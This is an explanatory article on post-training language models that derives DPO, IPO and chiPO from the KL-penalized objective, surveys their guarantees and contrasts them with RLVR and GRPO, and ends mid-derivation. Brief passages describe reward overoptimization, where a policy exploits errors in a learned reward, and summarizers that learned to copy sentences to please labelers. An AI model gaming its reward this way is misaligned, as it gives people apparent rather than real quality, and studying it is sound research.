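# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and the reach of preference-optimization theory

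## What are preference optimization and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards?

Preference optimization and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are two ways of training a language model after it has learned to predict text. Preference optimization trains the model on judgments, usually made by people, about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. RLVR uses a program to check whether each response is correct and trains the model on the result. In 2023 and 2024, researchers developed a large body of mathematical theory about preference optimization, much of it about one method, direct preference optimization (DPO). From late 2024, the leading developers put most of their new effort into RLVR.

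### The vocabulary of post-training

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A model that predicts web text well is not yet much use for answering questions. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, gives the example "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a series of dated news items. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gives two sentences about Bush and stops. The difference comes from post-training, which is all the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text.

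Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. SFT is limited because someone has to supply those examples. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards take responses from the model itself or from a dataset, and train the model using some measure of their quality.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy. It is written $\pi(y \mid x)$ and defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Since the model generates one token at a time, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training, including any reasoning and tool use. A reward is a number $r(x,y)$ assigned to a rollout,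 and training makes rollouts with high rewards more likely. Most methods also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how far the policy has drifted.

### A sum and a letter of condolence

The source of the reward depends on the prompt. Lambert's chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, in the same textbook, uses the prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The answer is 77. If the model has learned to put its final answer in a marked place, a few lines of code can extract the number and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. This program is called a verifier. Nobody has to read the responses, and the verifier scores the same answer the same way across thousands of rollouts.

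The prompt "Write a letter of condolence to a colleague whose mother has died" has no stored answer to compare a response with, and two excellent letters may have hardly a sentence in common. A program could check that the letter has fewer than 200 words and mentions the mother, but a cold and clumsy letter could pass both tests. A person can instead read two letters and label one as better, which is called a pairwise preference.

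One reason to ask people to compare letters, rather than score each one out of ten, is that they have trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this in early experiments at OpenAI, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In tests on synthetic tasks, they found comparisons almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are noisy too. When members of the research team each picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They agreed with hired labelers less often, 38% of the time when judging positive sentiment and 46% when judging summaries.

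The two kinds of feedback also leave out different information. A preference label shows which of two letters is better, but not whether both are bad. A verifier scores each answer separately, so two wrong sums both get 0. But two correct solutions both get 1 even if one is much clearer, so a developer who cares about clarity needs another way to measure it.

### The objective both can share

One formula covers both cases. It asks for the policy that solves

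$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average reward over prompts $x$ drawn from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and responses sampled from the policy. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses sampled from the policy. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy shifts probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this drift is penalized, and setting it to zero removes the penalty.

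A heavy penalty for diverging from the reference policy can keep a model from always answering correctly. Suppose the reference policy answers the prime-number question correctly half the time, and treat all right answers as one response and all wrong answers as another. A policy that is always right raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1, at a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for always being right is only 0.07, and the best policy is right almost every time. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 0.69, which exceeds the 0.5 gain in reward, and the best policy is right only about 73% of the time.

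*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of responses on which a learned reward is accurate, and it preserves variety by keeping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Ziegler and colleagues also made the penalty part of the task. They asked people to judge only the style of a text and relied on the reference policy to keep the text coherent and on topic. The concern about accuracy applies to learned rewards, and much less to a reward that comes from comparing a number with 77.

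### From preferences to a policy

The objective needs a number for each response, while a preference label only names a winner. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for comparing items of any kind (chess ratings rest on the same formula with a different scale). It assumes that each response has a hidden score, and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

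$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Suppose one letter of condolence has a score of 3 and another a score of 1. The difference is 2, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, so the model predicts that 88 of 100 comparisons will favor the first letter. Scores of 10 and 8 give exactly the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%.

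In practice the scores are unknown, so developers train a reward model to estimate them from the labels. They take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to score the responses people preferred higher than the ones they rejected. For each labeled pair the training loss is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the winner and $r_l$ that of the loser. If the reward model scores the two letters 3 and 1 and the labeler preferred the first, the loss is about 0.13. If the labeler preferred the second, the loss is about 2.13 and training pushes the scores toward each other.

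In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fine-tunes a model on examples, trains a reward model on preferences, and then optimizes the policy against the reward model under the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards, and had labelers choose among four texts at a time. With 5,000 such choices, they trained a model to continue stories in a more positive tone or with more physical description, and people preferred its continuations to those of the model without this training 86% of the time. Summarization went less smoothly. After 60,000 labels, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labelers liked the results, but the researchers suspected that some of them were using copying as a quick check for accuracy, which would have taught the reward model to favor copying.

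RLHF is also laborious, because it involves training several models and generating new text from the policy throughout. DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly on a dataset of response pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the Bradley–Terry assumption, this classification loss has the same optimum as RLHF. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat a standard form of RLHF at summarization and single-turn dialogue.

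DPO in this original form is offline, so it trains on a fixed dataset. The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is on-policy, so it trains on fresh samples from the current policy. This distinction is separate from the one between preferences and verifiable rewards, since RLHF, like DPO, learns from preferences.

### Rewarding what a program can check

RLVR uses reinforcement learning, as RLHF does, but replaces the reward model with a verifier. Lambert describes the training as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, updating the model toward the correct answers, and repeating, often with the same questions. The most common algorithm for the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same question.

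Arithmetic is the simplest case to verify. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on inputs with known correct outputs. Tests for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers might check that it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. Some developers give a reward only if every test passes, while others give partial credit based on the fraction that pass.

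The Tülu 3 paper introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024. Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls that the team first meant to call it "RL with Ground Truth rewards". They changed the name because a verifier does not always need a known answer. For example, many different programs can pass the same unit tests.

Researchers rewarded models for checked answers years before the method was called reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. In *Seq2SQL*, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to turn English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. During training, they ran each generated query on the database. A query that returned the right result earned +1, a valid query with a wrong result earned −1, and a string that was not valid SQL earned −2. They didn't rely on imitation alone because a query for men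 over 18 can list the two conditions in either order, and a model trained to imitate one order is penalized for writing the other. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test set slightly, from 57.1% to 59.4%. Checking the result doesn't catch every wrong query, however. Zhong and colleagues noted that counting names and counting social security numbers give the same total as long as no two people with different names share a number.

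Lambert lists other predecessors from 2022 onward, including STaR, which trained a model on its own worked solutions when they reached the right answer. According to him, RLVR was new mainly in making such training work without damaging a model's general abilities. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully with RLVR, and the rest of the industry soon adopted it.

### What a "share of training" could mean

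Preference theory is the body of mathematical results on learning a policy from pairwise preferences, whether by RLHF or by DPO and its variants. How much of real training it still describes depends partly on whether we measure training by examples or by compute. Suppose a developer runs RLVR on 900,000 rollouts and then DPO on 100,000 preference pairs. RLVR accounts for 90% of the examples but 98% of the post-training compute, because the rollouts are long and the model has to generate every one.

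A survey of recipes would simply count this developer as a user of preference optimization. Preferences account for 2% of its compute and one in ten of its training signals, meaning the individual rewards and labels from which the model learns. Their share of what shapes the model's final behavior is harder to measure. DPO may have set the tone and length of nearly every reply, while RLVR made the model able to fix difficult bugs. The count of signals can also change if the developer adds a grader, a language model that scores rollouts during training, often against a written rubric. The grader's scores are used in reinforcement learning, but they may reflect somebody's preferences.

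Even if only a small share of training learns from preferences, on any of these measures, parts of the theory may still apply. The KL-penalized objective contains a reward $r$ but does not depend on where it came from, so a theorem that uses only that objective may hold just as well for a verifier, while one that needs the Bradley–Terry model does not carry over in the same way. We therefore need to find out how much of training still learns from preferences, on each of the four measures, and which results of preference theory remain true when the reward comes from a program.

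## What did preference theory prove, and what did it assume?

Preference theory is about which policy is the optimum of the KL-penalized objective and how close a developer can get to it with a limited number of comparisons. The optimum has a short formula, and DPO follows from it in four steps. Most of the theorems are about the distance to the optimum, which depends on which responses the comparisons cover and what the model can represent. The main theorems date from 2023 to 2025, and researchers are still adding to them, as in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

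### DPO in four steps

The first step is to find the optimal policy. For one prompt $x$, the objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses sampled from the policy. Let $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Some algebra turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

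The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is highest when the policy matches $\pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. We get $\pi^*$ by multiplying the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a model can write only three letters of condolence, a warm one, a plain one and a cold one, with true scores of 3, 2 and 1. The reference policy usually writes the cold one. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives:

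| Letter | Score $r$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}} \times e^{r}$ | $\pi^*$ | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 3 | 0.20 | 4.02 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Plain | 2 | 0.30 | 2.22 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Cold | 1 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 0.18 | −1.03 |

The entries in the fourth column add up to $Z = 7.59$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal policy. Lowering the penalty to $\beta = 0.5$ would raise the probability of the warm letter to 0.80.

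Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{510}$ different responses of 100 tokens.

The second step is to solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

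In the table, $\log Z$ is 2.03, and adding it to the last column recovers the scores 3, 2 and 1. The optimal policy therefore determines the reward function, up to a constant for each prompt.

The third step is to substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both scores contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels:

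$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

For the warm and cold letters, the difference is $0.97 - (-1.03) = 2$, and $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88, the same prediction as from the original scores.

The last step is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and make the observed labels as likely as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

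$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The loss is the same as for a reward model, except that the policy's own probabilities supply the scores. Its gradient is

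$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The last bracket makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The factor before it, between 0 and 1, gives more weight to pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this weight.

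The weight also determines where training stops. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the warm letter's implicit reward exceeds the cold letter's by 2, a label for the warm letter has a weight of 0.12 and a label for the cold one 0.88. Out of 100 labels, 88 favor the warm letter and 12 the cold one, so their contributions to the gradient cancel. Given enough labels on every pair, DPO reaches the $\pi^*$ column of the table without computing $Z$.

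Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this change of variables loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Each family of reward functions that differ in this way contains one that can be written as $\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ for some policy $\pi$. The proof subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any member of the family. The proof requires a policy that can represent any distribution over responses, which no network of limited size can do.

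### Near-certain preferences

The two pulls can balance only if some labelers prefer the cold letter. If everyone prefers the warm one, Bradley–Terry can match the labels only with an infinite difference in scores. The optimal policy then gives the cold letter zero probability whether $\beta$ is 0.1 or 100, so the KL penalty has no effect on this pair. Unanimous labels are common in small datasets even when people disagree, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. If 80% of people prefer the warm letter and a developer asks three people at random, all three will choose it about half the time.

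Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, attribute the weakness to an approximation that DPO shares with RLHF, which is to replace pairwise preferences with a score for each response. They proposed a more general objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

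where $\mu$ is a fixed policy that supplies the opponents and $\Psi$ is any increasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log \frac{P}{1-P}$, then under Bradley–Terry it equals the difference in scores, and the objective is the one behind RLHF and DPO. The log-odds go to infinity as $P$ approaches 1. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses $\Psi(P) = P$, which never exceeds 1, so a unanimous label cannot overwhelm the penalty.

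For a dataset of pairs, this leads to the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big].$$

The IPO loss on a pair is zero when the two implicit rewards differ by exactly one half. An implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, so IPO's target for the gap between the two log-ratios is $\frac{1}{2\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one grow by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and then stop growing. On the same unanimous pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.47 at a gap of 5 to 0.007 at a gap of 50. Because a real training run stops after a finite number of steps, how far DPO moves the policy depends on the number of steps as well as on $\beta$. According to the survey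 *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed in a synthetic experiment that DPO can overfit in this way while IPO avoids it. IPO doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, but it still needs comparison labels and a reference policy.

### How many comparisons does a reward model need?

Labels can also mislead because there are too few of them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how the error of a reward model depends on the number of comparisons $n$. They assumed that the true reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \theta^{*\top} \phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d$ numbers describing the response, such as the output of a language model with its last layer removed, and $\theta^*$ is a list of $d$ unknown weights.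 Fitting the weights to Bradley–Terry labels by maximum likelihood gives an estimate $\hat\theta$ that satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The constant $C$ grows with the range of the rewards. Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features in the reward takes about twice as many.

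The subscript $\Sigma$ means that the error is measured only along directions in which the compared responses differ. If every pair in the dataset contains two letters of the same length, the estimated weight for length may be badly wrong without increasing this error. A policy trained against the reward model could then start writing 2,000-word letters.

Zhu and colleagues proved that always picking the response with the highest estimated reward can be a poor policy. In their example, which has only four possible responses, this policy falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons $n$ above one. A pessimistic policy's shortfall on the same problem shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. To find it, the developer takes all the weights $\theta$ that are consistent with the data, scores each policy by the least favorable of them, and picks the policy with the best score.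 Responses that are rare in the data have uncertain rewards, so this procedure penalizes them.

The pessimistic policy's guarantee contains a coverage term, which measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's responses. If this term is at most $\Lambda$, the shortfall is of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, and Zhu and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But finding the least favorable weights for a large neural network isn't practical. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF is a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy close to responses that the data covers.

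### What the comparisons have to cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, used coverage to separate DPO from RLHF, two methods that many researchers had considered equivalent. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a number $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi, \text{ prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

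The theory assumes that no response is much rarer under the reference policy than under any policy that training could produce. In a language model, the largest ratio between these two probabilities is enormous. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, a policy that always writes that response makes it $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as likely.

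A small example shows how DPO fails without global coverage. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The optimal policy gives the first two 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose also that $\beta = 1$ and that the implicit rewards DPO learns for these two responses are both too low by only 0.05. The trained policy then gives them probabilities of about 0.57 and 0.38, and the remaining 0.05 goes to the third. Since the reference probability of the third response is zero, the KL divergence is infinite and the value of the objective is $-\infty$. The problem doesn't show up in the data, which never includes the third response. Song and colleagues proved a similar result for IPO, so removing the Bradley–Terry assumption does not prevent this failure. An actual language model gives every response some probability,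 so the KL divergence would be finite but could be very large.

Under global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of its implicit reward on responses from the reference policy. In the proof, moving from the reference policy's responses to the trained policy's can multiply this error by up to $C_{\text{glo}}$.

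RLHF needs less coverage because it measures the KL divergence on fresh samples from the policy. Suppose the learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. The reference policy has a penalty of zero, so the trained policy can be better on the full objective only if its penalty is no larger than its gain in reward, which is at most $2R$. Its KL divergence is therefore at most $2R/\beta$, and only policies within that distance need to be covered. Song and colleagues call this local coverage. The shortfall is then of order $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{local}}$ is at most $C_{\text{glo}}$.

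The local constant can still be huge. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL divergence can reach 20, enough for a policy to give half its probability to a response that is more than $10^{17}$ times rarer under the reference policy. So the theorem proves that RLHF's guarantee is never worse than DPO's, but doesn't by itself prove that RLHF works well on a real dataset.

Song and colleagues tested a method called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which uses the DPO loss on the labeled pairs and adds what DPO lacks, a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabeled samples from the policy. On a summarization task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, against 44.4% for DPO's. HyPO's KL divergence was also lower, at about 49 against about 69 for DPO. HyPO still did worse than full RLHF. Song and colleagues suggest that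 a separate reward model may generalize better, a possibility their theory does not cover.

### A stronger penalty, or new labels

Song and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty was too weak to give RLHF a guarantee when the data covers only one good policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overoptimization, in which a policy gets worse by exploiting errors in a learned reward.

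One example has four responses. A safe response has a true reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.5. A rare good response has a reward of 1, a rare bad one has a reward of 0, and each has a reference probability of 0.05. A filler response has a reward of 0 and the remaining probability of 0.4. The learner must choose between two reward functions, the true one and another that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses. With ten comparisons, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

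Suppose it does, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the probability of the highest-scoring response by $e^{10}$, relative to a response that scores 0, so the DPO policy gives that bad response 94% of its probability. The policy's average true reward is about 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy. A larger $\beta$ reduces this risk but also prevents the policy from learning much when the reward is right. In a more elaborate version of the example, Huang and colleagues showed that no value of $\beta$ solves both problems.

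Their alternative, $\chi^2$-preference optimization ($\chi$PO), changes one line of DPO. If $z$ is the ratio $\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the implicit reward becomes $\beta(z + \log z)$ instead of $\beta \log z$. This corresponds to adding a second penalty, the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is half the average of $(z-1)^2$ over responses from the reference policy. Under the KL penalty alone, the ratio for a high-scoring response can grow as $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. With the second penalty, it grows only as $1 + R/\beta$, up to a constant. In the example, the $\chi$PO policy learns from the same wrong reward but assigns 26% probability to the bad response and 72% to the safe one, for an average true reward of 0.36.

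The guarantee depends on $C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\big]$, the coverage of a single policy $\pi$. If $\beta$ is well chosen, the shortfall of $\chi$PO from that policy is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent and $V$ bounds the differences between implicit rewards. The data therefore only has to cover one good policy for $\chi$PO to do about as well as that policy. The proof rests on an inequality that bounds the error of a reward model on a new policy's responses, using its error on the reference policy's responses and the $\chi^2$ divergence between the two policies. The penalty therefore charges a policy for the reward error it could exploit.

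The guarantee assumes that the policy class includes the optimum of the new objective. It is also weak when rewards have a wide range, because the factor $e^{2R}$ is already about 22,000 at $R = 5$. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is much better than another, nearly all labels favor the better one, so the labels contain little information about the size of the difference.

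Another solution is to collect new comparisons during training, so that people can label the responses the model is most uncertain about. Exploratory preference optimization, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by changing the loss. A common variant of DPO adds a supervised term that raises the probability of responses from the reference policy. Exploratory preference optimization reverses the sign of this term, which encourages the model to move away from the reference policy's usual responses, and people then label the new ones. Huang and colleagues proved that the term with its original sign doesn't prevent overoptimization on a fixed dataset, unless the set of possible policies has a convexity property that language models lack.

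The proof relies on optimism. If a model tries responses that might be good, it either finds better ones or learns that the ones it tried are bad. As Huang and colleagues note, the result holds without the convexity condition, but it still assumes the Bradley–Terry model and depends exponentially on the range of rewards.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. In the earlier example, the warm and cold letters had reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. If labelers preferred the warm letter, and its probability falls to 0.1 while the cold letter's falls to 0.01, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.04. The plain letter, which was not in the pair, now has a probability of 0.89.

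Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows it in a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the gap between preferred and rejected responses widens even as the log-probability of the preferred ones drifts down. Displacement could be dangerous in safety training. Suppose a pair contains two refusals to explain how to make a poison, one more polite than the other. DPO can widen the gap between them while making both less likely, and the loss function doesn't stop that probability from shifting to responses that give the instructions.

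Huang and colleagues' four-response example follows the same pattern. The comparisons contain only the safe and filler responses, and DPO makes both less likely. The safe response drops from 50% to 6%, and nearly all of the probability goes to a bad response that no labeler has seen. $\chi$PO instead makes the safe response more likely.

Song and colleagues proved that displacement can also be useful. They considered policies whose probabilities depend on known features of each response. Suppose labelers consistently prefer letters with more personal detail, and the best letter has more detail than any in the dataset. A policy that learns this preference should raise the probability of that letter, even if every letter in the data becomes less likely. Song and colleagues constructed a case in which DPO does this. The preferred response loses probability in both the good case and the bad one,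 so a developer who watches only its probability cannot tell which has occurred.

### When the model cannot represent the answer

Most of these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the class of models in use contains the true reward function or the optimal policy. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, studied what happens when this assumption fails. They assumed unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, so any failure must come from limits on what the models can represent. They judged both methods by the KL-penalized objective with the true reward.

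| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can be better |

When only the policy is too limited, RLHF still learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO looks for the policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons, which may not be the one with the highest value. Collecting fresh comparisons during DPO does not always close this gap. When only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimizes the wrong reward, while DPO can fit the labels directly. If both are too limited in equivalent ways, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and DPO with fresh comparisons can outperform both.

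Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token before the later ones exist. The policy's implicit reward for the first token therefore has to include the value of everything that could follow, so the policy can need to be complicated even when the reward is simple.

They proved that this matters even when both models can represent the right answer, using a task with a two-token response. The true reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can use this sparsity to reach a small error with about $k \log d$ comparisons, whereas DPO needs about $d$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the reward model needs roughly 90 comparisons and DPO needs roughly 10,000, ignoring constants.

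The result is less decisive for large datasets. The lower bound on DPO's error shrinks as $d/n$, faster than the upper bound proved for the practical version of reward learning, which shrinks as $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. In this example, the two bounds no longer separate the methods beyond about a million comparisons. Shi and colleagues also tested the prediction on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, using between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs. A separate reward model ranked responses better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell.

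### The assumptions behind the theorems

Five assumptions recur in these results, although few of the theorems need all of them:

1. The feedback consists of comparisons, and a known choice model describes how people make them. Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that a labeler adds independent random noise to the score of each response and picks the higher total. The noise has to follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. The underlying scores also rule out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. IPO works without this choice model, but for general preferences Huang and colleagues proved that no method can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data covers one good policy.

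2. The comparisons form a fixed dataset, which people labeled before training began. This applies to DPO, IPO and $\chi$PO, and also to the form of RLHF that Song and colleagues analyzed. RLHF does generate fresh responses, but a reward model trained on the old comparisons scores them. Exploratory preference optimization and online versions of DPO replace this assumption with a supply of new labels.

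3. There is a reference policy, and a KL penalty keeps the trained policy near it. Without the penalty, the formula for $\pi^*$ has no meaning and the derivation of DPO fails at the first step. In the analyses by Song and Huang and their colleagues, the reference policy also generates the responses that people compare, so it determines what the data covers. The bound of Zhu and colleagues on the error of a reward model does not use a reference policy.

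4. The whole response is a single action with a single reward. Song and colleagues consider this a reasonable simplification, because a model's next state is just the text so far plus the token it has chosen. A label then contains no information about which sentence made a letter better. Zhu and colleagues extended their results to sequences of actions in an environment that can respond unpredictably, though still under a linear reward.

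5. The reward or policy class is realizable. Zhu and colleagues assume a linear reward with known features, and Rafailov and colleagues allow the policy to be any distribution at all. Song and colleagues instead assume directly that the learned reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses. In practice, a reward model may be much smaller than the policy it trains. Shi and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, where a reward model with 6 billion parameters trained a policy with 175 billion.

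## How does GRPO-style training work?

GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and makes those with above-average scores for the group more likely. It needs no comparison labels and no model of how people choose. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, took the scores from a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took them from a verifier instead.

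### From rewards to updates

For one prompt $x$, the average reward of a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ is $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. To raise it, a developer needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. Like $Z(x)$ in the derivation of DPO, the sum has too many terms to compute. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which turns the gradient into an average over sampled responses:

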